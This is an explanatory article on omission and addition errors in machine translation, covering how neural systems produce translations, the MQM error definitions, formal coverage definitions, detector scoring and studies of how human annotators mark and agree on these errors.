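# Over-translation and under-translation in machine translation: definition, detection and scoring

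## How machine translations are produced and judged

Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language into another by a computer program. Researchers call the input text the source, the program's output the translation, and a human translation of the same text, kept for comparison, the reference. Some translation errors, usually called coverage errors, concern how much of the source's content the translation conveys. A system may leave out part of the source, which is called omission or under-translation. It may also add or repeat content that the source doesn't support, which is called addition, repetition or over-translation.

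*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) illustrates an omission with a German translation of "Please exit the plane after landing" that leaves out "after landing". Translation A in the table follows this example. B and C are made-up variants, one with an addition and one with a repetition.

| | German translation | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug nach der Landung. | none |
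| A | Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug. | "after landing" is missing |
| B | Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug nach der Landung durch die hintere Tür. | adds "through the rear door" |
| C | Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug das Flugzeug nach der Landung. | has "the plane" twice |

### Word by word

Present-day systems are neural networks that write a translation one word at a time (strictly one token at a time, and a token can be a piece of a word). Given the source, the network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the opening word. The program picks one, and the network computes fresh probabilities given the source and the words so far. This goes on until the program picks a marker that ends the text. If X is the source and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the words of the translation Y, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

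p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X, y₁) × p(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

If the network gives "nach" a probability of 0.6 and the full stop 0.3 after "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug", a program that always picks the most likely word will choose "nach" and go on to mention the landing. A program that picks words at random according to their probabilities will choose the full stop three times in ten, producing translation A. Neither program keeps track of which source words it has already translated, which is one reason neural systems lose content.

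A large language model translates in the same way, except that its input is a prompt containing the source text and an instruction to translate it. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that most participants in 2025 used large language models, usually after further training on translation. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

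Some teams now generate several translations of each segment (the unit of text, often a sentence or a paragraph, that a system translates and evaluators score) and choose one. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate a series of candidates, using a prompt that asked for refinement. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes was selected. With this method, a complete translation reaches the user only if the judging model prefers it to a smoother one that omits something.

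Phrase-based statistical systems were the standard until neural networks displaced them in the second half of the 2010s. They cut the source sentence into short word sequences, looked up a translation for each in a table learned from existing translations, and rearranged the pieces using a model of the target language. The search could finish only when the pieces covered every source word, so the system could not stop partway through the sentence. It could still lose content when the table paired a phrase with too short a translation.

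### Adequacy and fluency

The practice of judging meaning and wording separately comes from the United States Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which in 1991 began evaluating the translation systems it funded. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that in 1992 panels of professional translators graded the output as if a human had translated it. Finding enough experts who were free for a week or more was very hard, and getting them to agree was harder, so ARPA dropped the panels and instead asked people who knew only English two simpler questions.

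Evaluators rated adequacy and fluency on scales from one to five. Adequacy is the degree to which a translation conveys the meaning. To judge it, evaluators saw a professional translation cut into fragments and rated how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine's version. White and O'Connell (1994) explain in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* that a one meant the content was absent or almost incomprehensible and a five meant it was all there. For fluency, evaluators rated each sentence as a piece of English, without seeing the professional translation. In 1994 they converted each rating r to (r − 1)/4 and averaged the results over the passage, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

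In the German example, the same method splits the complete translation into "please exit the plane" and "after landing". Translation A scores a five and a one on these, so its adequacy is 0.5, while its fluency is 1.0. Translation C has full adequacy and loses points only for fluency. Translation B gets 1.0 for both, even though it adds a door, because adequacy measures only how much of the professional translation's content appears in the machine's output. Adequacy in this original sense therefore detects missing content but not additions.

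Fluency and adequacy judgements also ranked real systems differently. In the 1993 evaluation, Candide, a statistical French–English system from IBM, scored 0.580 for fluency and 0.670 for adequacy, while the commercial system Systran scored 0.540 and 0.743. The fluency gap is small, but the scores show that the more fluent system can convey less of the source's meaning. They do not measure omission, because wrong words lower adequacy as well as missing ones. Readers can see from broken grammar that something has gone wrong, but to find the fault in a well-formed sentence such as A, someone has to compare it with the source or a reference.

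Human evaluators now mostly mark the errors they find and give one overall score. In the protocol described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, highlight the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. The scale's descriptions combine the two older questions of whether a translation preserves the meaning and whether it reads naturally. The top band, from 85, requires complete meaning transfer and perfect naturalness, while the band from 45 to 60 covers noticeable inaccuracies or omissions as well as awkward phrasing. A reader therefore cannot tell from a score of 55 alone whether the translation omits content or is only awkwardly phrased.

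### Scoring with and without a reference

Human judging is slow and expensive, so developers rely on programs that score translations automatically. A reference-based metric compares the translation with a reference. The crudest version counts shared words. If the complete German sentence is the reference, A contains five of its eight words, or 62.5%, while B and C contain all eight. But if the human translator had written "Verlassen Sie die Maschine bitte nach der Landung", with another common word for the plane, the complete translation would contain only six of the reference's eight words, although it leaves nothing out. Learned metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict a quality score, and they can give credit for synonyms.

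Quality estimation scores a translation from the source alone, without a reference. This is useful because references are often unavailable. In the call for its general translation task, WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. But without a reference, a score is less closely tied to the source's meaning, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that quality estimation models sometimes preferred translations in the wrong language. The study collected up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents and had two quality estimation models rank them. A language identification program then labelled 154 of the top-ranked translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, because the program confused Indonesian with Malay. The other 145 were real errors. Of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh,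 51 had a top-ranked translation in Russian, because the models scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed the problem.

Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models performed strongly when judging whole systems, but older metrics with access to a reference translation still did better on individual segments. The second result matters more for detecting omissions and additions, because these errors occur in individual segments.

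### Word alignment

A word alignment is a set of links between source words and translation words that correspond in meaning. In the complete German sentence, "Please" links to "Bitte", "exit" to "verlassen", "the" to "das", "plane" to "Flugzeug", "after" to "nach" and "landing" to "Landung", so all six English words are linked. In translation A, "after" and "landing" link to nothing, which is called a null alignment. In B, every English word is linked, but the four German words "durch die hintere Tür" have no English counterpart. In C, "the" and "plane" each link to two German words.

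A word without a counterpart in the other language may signal an error but does not prove one. Even the complete translation contains "Sie" and "der", which German grammar requires but which have no English counterparts in this sentence. An alignment program may link them to a neighbouring word or leave them unlinked, and neither result indicates an error.

### Scoring a detector

A detector of omissions or additions can raise false alarms or miss real errors. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors that it finds. If 50 of 1,000 translations contain an omission, and a detector flags 40 translations, 20 of them correctly, its precision is 20/40, or 50%, and its recall is 20/50, or 40%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 44% here. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector needs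 both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

Whether an F1 score is good depends on how common the errors are. Human annotators found an omission in 484 and an addition in 162 of the 4,839 English–German segments on which Vamvas and Sennrich tested their detector. A program that flagged every segment would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% for omissions and 3.3% for additions, giving F1 scores of about 18% and 6.5%. A detector's F1 on such data is meaningful only if it is higher than those figures.

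Evaluators can also score how accurately a program locates errors. In its error-detection task, WMT (2026) pairs each stretch of text that a program highlights with one that a human annotator marked, and computes precision and recall from the characters they share. In translation B, the added phrase "durch die hintere Tür" is 21 characters long. A program that highlighted only "hintere Tür", 11 characters, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 52% on that error. The error in translation A is an omission, which leaves no text to highlight, so the task has a separate field for omissions.

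Many detectors return a score for how suspicious a translation looks, and someone must choose the threshold above which to flag it. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of faulty translations caught against the share of sound ones wrongly flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn faulty translation scores higher than a randomly drawn sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two faulty translations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty translation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

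Unlike precision, ROC AUC does not depend on how rare errors are. Suppose a detector's threshold catches 80% of faulty translations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 translations are faulty, it produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 47%. If only 10 are faulty, it produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and precision drops to 7.5%. A detector with a high ROC AUC can therefore still give a human reviewer mostly false alarms.

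### Correlation with human scores

General quality metrics do not look for particular errors, so researchers check them by correlation with human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's correlation compares the order of every pair of items. Without ties, it equals the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If people give three translations 90, 70 and 40 points and a metric gives them 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50, Pearson's correlation is high, at 0.86, because the metric puts the bad translation far below the others. Kendall's is only (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, because the metric puts the two better translations in the wrong order.

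The three quality estimation models that Kanojia and colleagues used agreed closely over the full pool of candidates, with Pearson correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, but mostly because all three could tell usable translations from broken ones. When the team took 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 WMT data and kept only the translations that people had rated best, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. These correlations are low partly because the human scores in this group average 94 out of 100 and vary little. Even so, a missing phrase such as "after landing" in an otherwise excellent translation has to be detected within this range, where xCOMET and CometKiwi correlated only weakly with human scores.

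A metric can also give a misleading ranking of whole systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry in the 2025 WMT comparison, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that human evaluators placed it considerably below the top systems.

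## What counts as an omission or an addition

The translation "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug" clearly omits "after landing" from its source. Other cases are less clear, such as when a translator drops a filler word on purpose, explains a foreign institution to readers who don't know it, or reverses the meaning of a sentence by leaving out one short word. Whether these count as omissions or additions depends on the definition, which varies among researchers and translation companies.

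### The MQM definitions

Many evaluators who mark individual errors use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a typology of translation errors. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018) lists more than 100 types in a hierarchy. Two of the broadest categories are accuracy and fluency. Accuracy, which machine translation researchers usually call adequacy, concerns the relation between source and translation. Fluency errors are faults in the text itself, whether or not it is a translation, so a fault that can be found only by comparing the two texts is not a fluency error.

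Omission and addition are types of accuracy error, defined in full on the page of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*. An omission is source content missing from the translation, such as a whole paragraph. An addition is "text not present in the source", such as part of another translation pasted in by accident. W3C, the web standards organisation, hosts the group but doesn't endorse its work.

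The definition of omission refers to content, while the definition of addition refers to text. Taken literally, every word of a German translation is text not present in an English source, so "text" has to mean text whose content is not in the source. Neither definition sets a minimum amount of content that counts. Exceptions come from the definition of accuracy, the parent category, which requires a translation to reflect the source "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications". The specifications are the requirements for the particular job, such as who will read the translation and what the translator may change.

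MQM has separate error types for content that is missing for reasons other than translation. If the source lacks a necessary step in a procedure, the error type is completeness, and the translator is not at fault. If the translation is complete but a text box slid off the page during layout, the error type is missing text, which belongs to design.

Over-translation and under-translation are separate error types from omission and addition. An over-translation is more specific than the source, for example when the word used for "boy" applies only to young boys. An under-translation is less specific, for example when the source names a particular type of military officer and the translation refers to officers in general. Sometimes the target language requires a more specific word. The English word "cousin" doesn't show whether the person is male or female, but a German translator has to write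 either "Cousin" or "Cousine". Lommel and colleagues do not count such necessary differences as errors, though an annotator may still note them.

Each type also has a label for whether a program might detect it automatically, which is "yes" for omission and addition and "no" for mistranslation, over-translation and under-translation.

### Two senses of over-translation

Researchers on neural machine translation use these two terms differently. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) used over-translation for source words that a system needlessly translates several times, and under-translation for source words it fails to translate. In this sense, the German sentence with "das Flugzeug" twice is an over-translation, and the one without "nach der Landung" is an under-translation.

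Later writers widened over-translation from repeated words to any added content. Saunders (2022), in *Issue #180*, a blog post for the translation company RWS, uses over-translation to mean addition and under-translation to mean omission. Vamvas and Sennrich use both words this way in the title of their paper, but mention in a footnote that MQM reserves them for wording that is too specific or not specific enough. The translation software company Lilt lists addition, omission, over-translation, under-translation and untranslated text as five separate errors in its help pages. A reviewer who reports ten over-translations could therefore mean ten repeated words, ten added phrases or ten words that are too specific.

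The neural use can be called the coverage sense and the MQM use the specificity sense. The table shows how the same faults are classified under each sense.

| Fault | Coverage sense | MQM type |
|---|---|---|
| "the plane" appears twice | over-translation | duplication |
| "through the rear door" is added | over-translation, in the wider use | addition |
| "after landing" is missing | under-translation | omission |
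| "boy" becomes a word for young boys | none | over-translation |
| a particular type of officer becomes "officer" | none | under-translation |

The two senses are harder to separate than the table suggests. "Please exit the plane" is less specific than "Please exit the plane after landing", so by its wording MQM's definition of under-translation would fit omissions too. In practice the difference is whether the translation has a vaguer word or no word at all, even if the reader loses the same information. If the source has "a colonel" and the translation has "an officer", that is an under-translation in the specificity sense. If the source has "an officer with the rank of colonel" and the translation again has "an officer", an annotator would mark an omission because a whole phrase is missing.

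Translation scholars had a third meaning for over-translation well before either of these. In *Stylistique comparée du français et de l'anglais* (1958), Jean-Paul Vinay and Jean Darbelnet used the term ("surtraduction") for the mistake of treating one unit of thought as two. The French "aller chercher" is literally "go" and "look for", but together the two verbs mean "fetch". Translating "va chercher le médecin" as "go and look for the doctor" renders each verb exactly once, but wrongly suggests that nobody knows where the doctor is.

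### A formal definition of coverage

To define coverage formally, divide the source into units of content s₁, s₂, …, sₘ and the translation into units t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. Then link each source unit to every translation unit that conveys its content. A unit can have several links. If S and T are the two sets of units and L is the set of links:

omissions = { s in S : there is no t in T with (s, t) in L }

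additions = { t in T : there is no s in S with (s, t) in L }

A translation covers the source exactly if it has no omissions or additions. For example, "Please exit the plane after landing" can be divided into "please", "exit", "the plane" and "after landing". The translation that stops after "Flugzeug" omits only "after landing", and the version with "durch die hintere Tür" adds only that phrase.

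The version with "das Flugzeug" twice passes, because both copies link to "the plane". The definition needs a third condition to catch it. A repetition occurs when the translation conveys a source unit in full more often than the source does. The words "in full" are necessary because one source word may need several words in the translation. For example, "exit" can become "steigen Sie … aus", where "steigen" and "aus" together mean "get out". Both link to "exit", but neither conveys it alone, so they don't count as a repetition.

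The result depends on how finely one divides the texts. With the four units above, the translation that lacks "after landing" omits a quarter of the source. With single words as units, it omits two of six, or a third. If the whole sentence is one unit, someone might well link it to the incomplete German sentence and find no omission. With single-word units, even the complete translation appears to contain two additions, "Sie" and "der".

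Vamvas and Sennrich take their units from a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar that groups words into nested phrases. Each unit must be a complete branch of the tree that forms an unbroken stretch of text and contains at least one content word, such as a noun, main verb, adjective or number. "After landing" and "the plane" qualify, but "the" does not. Requiring a content word avoids most false alarms from grammatical words, but some grammatical differences still cause them. When a system translated "He added" as "Er fügte hinzu", their program flagged "hinzu" as an addition. On its own the word means "additionally", but here it is the detached first part of the verb "hinzufügen" ("to add"), and a human rater found nothing wrong with it.

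They also define coverage without links. A translation has the best coverage if it uses as little information as possible and as much as necessary to convey the source. It therefore contains an addition if deleting part of it would convey the source better, and an omission if it would better suit the source with part deleted. "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug" suits "Please exit the plane" better than "Please exit the plane after landing", so "after landing" is an omission. Removing "durch die hintere Tür" or the second "das Flugzeug" improves those translations, so both are additions. Removing "Sie" from the complete translation only makes it ungrammatical, so "Sie" is not an addition.

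### Hard cases

The next table shows seven cases on which definitions disagree or give a doubtful answer. Most of the examples are made up.

| Case | Example | MQM type | Under the link definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | "should not be administered" becomes "should be administered" | mistranslation | omission, if "not" is a unit |
| Text left in the source language | "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug after landing" | untranslated | no error, if a copy counts as a counterpart |
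| Duplication | "das Flugzeug das Flugzeug" | duplication, under fluency | repetition |
| Required pronoun | Spanish "Llegó tarde" becomes "He arrived late" | no error | addition, if "he" is a unit |
| Cultural gloss | "Number 10" becomes "Number 10, the prime minister's office" | addition, unless the specifications allow it | addition |
| Dropped filler | "Well, you know, it rained" becomes "It rained" | omission, unless the specifications allow it | omission |
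| Wrong word | "after landing" becomes "after the meal" | mistranslation | one omission and one addition, or neither |

**Dropped negation.** In an example from MQM, the source warns against giving a medicine in doses above 200 mg, and the translation recommends such doses. Lommel and colleagues describe this as an omitted negation but classify it as a mistranslation. One reason to do so is that leaving out content usually produces a weaker statement that is still true (as when "she left after lunch" becomes "she left"), whereas leaving out "not" produces a statement that contradicts the source. Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation studies at the University of Geneva, has a separate error type for "opposite meaning" alongside omission and addition. Under the deletion test, however, the dropped negation is clearly an omission, because the translation would be perfect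 if the source had no "not".

The classification affects which omissions are counted. Counting omissions from MQM labels leaves out dropped negations, which are among the most harmful. Vamvas and Sennrich's units have the same gap because the grammatical scheme behind their parser classes "not" as a particle, which they don't treat as a content word. Their program therefore never tests whether "not" alone is missing.

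**Text left in the source language.** If "after landing" is left in English, a German reader who knows no English learns no more than if it had been omitted. But some text should be copied, so MQM's "untranslated" error type covers only content that should have been translated. MQM has another type for the opposite mistake, such as writing the name Apple Computers in Japanese characters when it should have stayed in English. A link definition that treats all copies alike will either miss sentences that should have been translated or flag company names. Tu and colleagues use "untranslated" for words that are missing from the translation, whereas MQM uses it for words that are present but still in the source language.

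**Duplication.** MQM classes duplication as a fluency error because a reader can usually notice it without the source, as in "The man the man whom she saw". But some repetitions can only be judged against the source. A verse that appears twice in a translated song may be a system's mistake or the chorus. A system may also repeat itself in different words, for example "das Flugzeug" and then "die Maschine". Under MQM's rule, an error that can only be found by comparison with the source is not a fluency error. The nearest accuracy type is addition, although the repeated words add nothing new. The number of additions in a study can therefore depend on whether the annotators counted such repetitions as additions.

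Spanish can leave out a subject pronoun because the verb ending shows the person, but English needs one. "Llegó" therefore already contains most of the meaning of "he", except gender, since the same form also fits a woman. If an earlier sentence mentions a man, "he" adds nothing. Otherwise the translator has added information, because English usually requires a choice between "he" and "she". Like the choice between "Cousin" and "Cousine", this is not an error under MQM's note on necessary over-translation. The deletion test gives the same result, since "Arrived late" is no improvement. The pronoun counts as an addition only under a definition that links single words.

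**Cultural glosses.** British readers know that "Number 10" is the prime minister's office, but many foreign readers don't, so a translator may add an explanation. Stating in the translation what the source leaves implicit is called explicitation. In *Shifts of Cohesion and Coherence in Translation* (1986), Shoshana Blum-Kulka hypothesized that translations tend to be more explicit than their sources even where the target language's grammar doesn't require it. She was mainly concerned with connectives and other words that tie a text together, but the idea extends to glosses. If she is right, a program that counts everything without a source counterpart as an addition will find additions in good human translations as well as in bad machine ones. The deletion test has the same problem, because a version without the gloss contains less and matches the source more closely.

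Some source words are fillers or redundant and need no counterpart in the translation. One system translated "in the next few days" as "in den nächsten Tagen", literally "in the next days". Vamvas and Sennrich's program flagged "few" as omitted, but a human rater found that it didn't need translating. Another system translated "medical drug supply", in a headline about the UK, as "medizinische Versorgung", which has no word for "drug". The rater agreed that something was wrong, but added that the missing information was trivial or that readers could infer it. The translation of a Chinese sentence about applications from Russian farming businesses left out the word for "at present". A rater counted this as missing information, although three earlier annotators had marked no error in the sentence.

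The link definition handles redundancy within the source more easily. If "each and every passenger" becomes "jeder Passagier", both "each" and "every" link to "jeder", so neither counts as omitted. A cruder method that compared the number of units on each side would report an omission.

Under the link definition, a wrong word can count as one error or two, depending on what "link" means. For example, a system might translate "after landing" as "after the meal". If linked units must have the same meaning, "landing" and "meal" are unlinked, and the translation contains one omission and one addition. If a link only means that the system put one in place of the other, the two are linked and the error is a mistranslation. MQM annotators would count one error. UCLouvain's *TAS 2.0 annotation manual* (2021) also keeps omission and addition separate from distortions of meaning.

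This overlap also occurs in practice. Of the stretches that Vamvas and Sennrich's program flagged in Chinese–English translations, human raters classified more than 10% as some other accuracy error, such as a mistranslation. There is no natural cut-off between a mistranslation and an omission or addition. "After take-off" clearly mistranslates "after landing", but "after a chat with the pilot" is hard to see as a translation of it at all. The line between mistranslation and hallucination, which is translated content unrelated to the source, is similarly unclear.

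### The limits of a formal count

The glosses and fillers support a general argument against purely formal definitions, which consider only the source and the translation. A translation of "He works at Number 10" might add "the prime minister's office". This gloss is good translating in a newspaper for foreign readers, but an error in a certified translation of a witness statement, because it attributes to the witness words that the witness never used. Since the two texts are the same in both cases, a formal procedure must produce the same result for both, and one result will be wrong. Smaller units or more accurate links would not help, because the deciding information is in neither text.

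In some examples on the W3C page, even complete coverage is a fault. The translated user guide for a wireless base station faithfully includes legal notices that the target country doesn't need and lacks notices that it does. In another example, a Hungarian novel full of references to Hungarian popular culture is translated for readers in Quebec. Under the specifications, the translator should replace those references with ones from Quebec. A coverage count would record each replacement as an omission and an addition, so it would give a better score to a translation that kept references its readers can't understand.

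The usual reply is to add the translation brief as an input. The brief is the client's statement of what the translation is for and how closely it should follow the source. Several definitions already depend on one. W3C's glossary *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". The international standard ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2024), covers human translation and machine translation, with or without human correction. It defines evaluation as comparing the translation with the source and classifying errors "with respect to translation evaluation specifications", which are based on requirements agreed between the client and the translation provider. Transius calls its error types "unjustified omission" and "unjustified addition", so a justified omission is not an error.

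A materiality test also measures how much a difference matters. ISO 5060, as the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) describes it, has seven main error categories, including accuracy, and three levels of severity (critical, major and minor). *Translation and language errors in the Indonesian–English translation* summarises SICAL, a Canadian system for measuring translation quality, as treating a "significant omission" as a major error, and other omissions and all additions as minor. Treating all additions as minor is hard to defend if the addition is, for example, an extra instruction in a medical leaflet. The amount of text is a poor guide to severity, since leaving out the word "not" can turn a warning about a medicine into a recommendation.

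An evaluator first uses the formal definition to find a unit without a counterpart, then asks whether the brief permits the difference and, if it doesn't, how serious the consequences are. For example, film subtitles normally leave out "Well, you know" because viewers have little time to read, but omitting it from a court transcript may be a serious error, because hesitation can affect how much a court believes a witness.

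There is some evidence that weighting errors by severity captures information that a simple count loses. Gudoshnikov (2025), in *Student Errors in Translations of Instrumental Texts from Russian to English*, marked 554 problems in translations by three postgraduate students and weighted each by seriousness. The number of errors barely correlated with the translations' grades, but their total weight correlated quite well. However, he was the only annotator, and he describes the result as a sign that his own judgement was stable across the two ways of marking. Another evaluator might have weighted the errors differently.

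Gudoshnikov also found the weights difficult to assign. The purpose of a translation was often poorly defined, and he calls judgements about how much an error damages that purpose "largely intuitive". He often used "Significant", one of his four levels of seriousness, for cases he was unsure about, and he expects scales with fewer levels to give more consistent results. He chose workplace and educational texts because their purpose was fairly easy to recognise, and the purpose of a novel or a social media post would be harder to identify.

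Machine translation often comes without a brief, so the evaluator has to assume one. If a translation should convey exactly what is on the page, every gloss is an addition and every dropped filler an omission. If it should read as a good translator would have written it, many of these are not errors, but the evaluator has to decide what a good translator would do. The same output can therefore have different error rates in two studies that both use MQM. With large language models, the user can write the brief into the prompt, for example by asking for explanations of British institutions. An evaluator who sees only the source and the translation would mark those explanations as additions.

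A formal count can still produce a list of candidates for someone who knows the brief to check. That person's judgement matters more when the missing piece is small. Whether leaving out "few" or "at present" counts as an omission depends almost entirely on the brief and the materiality test, but a missing paragraph nearly always counts, because hardly any brief allows one to be left out unless it asks for a summary or an abridged version.

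## How people mark and count these errors

To find out how often a system omits or adds content, someone has to compare its translations with the sources and record the errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted MQM for this purpose in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The WMT task that compares automatic metrics has used MQM annotations as its human standard since that year.

### An MQM annotation step by step

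Freitag and colleagues employed professional translators with MQM training, all native speakers of the target language. Such people are scarce and expensive. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that trained experts can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers who only give scores. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) reports that only two of the 24 people recruited to mark errors finished.

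An annotator sees the source and the translation side by side and works through the document in order. For the German translation that stops after "Flugzeug", the annotator highlights "after landing" in the source and chooses "omission" from a list of 22 error types. The annotator then rates the error as major, minor or neutral. A major error may confuse or mislead readers because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it causes no loss of meaning. Neutral is for personal preferences. The missing "after landing" is probably major, since passengers could take the German sentence as an instruction to leave at once.

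The description of minor errors fits omissions badly because an omission always loses content. An annotator who rates an omission as minor has decided that the lost content hardly mattered. In the English–German part of the study, annotators rated only 13.4% of omissions as major.

Each error then receives a weight:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
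| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to analyse ("non-translation") | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. An annotator's score for a segment is the sum of the weights of the errors they marked. The segment's final score is the average over its annotators, and 0 is the best score. In the German example, one annotator might mark a major omission, another a minor omission, and a third a major omission and a minor style error. Their scores would be 5, 1 and 6, and the segment would score 4.

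Some schemes divide severity more finely. RATE has five levels, the lowest for "negligible or arguable" errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) converts RATE annotations into MQM scores by counting levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major, and discarding level 1. An annotator might well rate a dropped filler word as level 1, in which case it would not affect the score.

### Source-side marks and the five-error cap

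Annotators highlight additions in the translation but omissions in the source, where the missing content is. They can notice an addition while reading the translation, but to find an omission they have to check whether each part of the source has a counterpart in the translation.

The difference also complicates comparisons between annotators. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared errors marked by people and by language models. One measure was how much the marked text overlapped in the translation, and any mark without a position there counted as unmatched. If this rule is taken literally, an omission that both the person and the model found counts as a missed error and a false alarm.

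The MQM score also ignores the length of an error. A missing sentence is one unbroken stretch of the source, so an annotator can mark it as a single omission with a 5-point penalty, the same as for a missing phrase like "after landing".

To limit the influence of long segments, Freitag and colleagues let annotators mark at most five errors per segment and asked for the most severe ones if there were more. If a segment has five major mistranslations and one minor omission, the omission is not recorded, and if it has eight major omissions, only five are recorded. In a segment labelled "non-translation", annotators mark no other errors. The undercount of omissions is greatest in poor translations and long segments, so omission rates per paragraph and per sentence are not directly comparable.

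When one stretch of text contained several errors, annotators recorded only the most severe. If the errors were equally severe, they chose the type that came first in the list, which begins with addition, omission and mistranslation. Annotators who followed the order strictly would label a doubtful case such as "after the meal" for "after landing" as an addition.

### How often professional translators found them

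Researchers were already counting errors by type when neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones. In *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017), professional translators marked errors in educational texts that both kinds of system had translated from English into four languages. The neural output was more fluent and had fewer errors overall, but the results for some error types were mixed.

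Freitag and colleagues' much larger study used the news texts from WMT 2020, with 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. Each segment had ten translations. Humans produced three of the English–German translations and two of the Chinese–English ones, and the rest came from the top WMT systems and a few others that the team added for variety. Six annotators worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment. They did not know which system or person had produced a translation.

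| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Share of omissions rated major | 13.4% | 61.3% |
| Omission points per segment, machine | 0.091 | 0.505 |
| Omission points per segment, human | 0.070 | 0.646 |
| Additions as a share of all errors | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Share of additions rated major | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Addition points per segment, machine | 0.025 | 0.025 |
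| Addition points per segment, human | 0.067 | 0.110 |

Mistranslations were far more common, making up 33.2% of errors for English–German and 42.2% for Chinese–English. The shares in the table include errors in human translations as well as machine output.

Human translators made far fewer errors overall, but they had more addition points than the machines in both language pairs, and more omission points in Chinese–English. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators may give up some accuracy for fluency. They also cite Fischer and Läubli (2020), who found that omissions affected similar numbers of segments in human and machine translations. Some of the human errors may be glosses or cuts that a client would have accepted, since the annotators had no translation brief. An omission count therefore doesn't measure how much worse machines are than people.

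Shares are also a poor guide to how often a reader meets an omission, but the points allow a rough estimate. If 13.4% of omissions weigh 5 points and the rest weigh 1, the average English–German omission weighs about 1.54 points. Dividing 0.091 by 1.54 gives 0.059, or about one omission in every 17 machine-translated segments. The same calculation gives about one in 7 for Chinese–English. For additions, it gives about one in 50 for English–German and one in 100 for Chinese–English. These estimates assume that machine errors were major as often as human ones and that no errors were neutral.

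Comparing systems on such rare errors takes a lot of data. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable English–German ranking needs 951 segment ratings per system. At the rates above, those ratings would include about 56 omissions and 19 additions. That is probably too few additions to separate two similar systems.

### How far annotators agree

Freitag and colleagues gave each annotator about the same amount of work from each system, so the annotators' average scores should have been similar. Instead, the averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English–German and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese–English. Even similar averages would not prove that annotators had found the same errors. Other studies have checked this directly.

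*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used WMT data from 2023, in which every English–German and Chinese–English segment has three separate MQM annotations. Two marks counted as a match if they had the same type and shared at least one character. The F1 between human annotators was 0.36 for omissions and 0.26 for additions, so if two annotators each marked 100 omissions, 36 would match. The F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, and 0.51 when marks could match regardless of type.

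Annotators also disagree with their own earlier work. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to mark the same English–German documents again two months later. The annotators marked at least part of the same text as an error in only 29.3% of cases, and in 8.4% when the severity and detailed error type also had to match.

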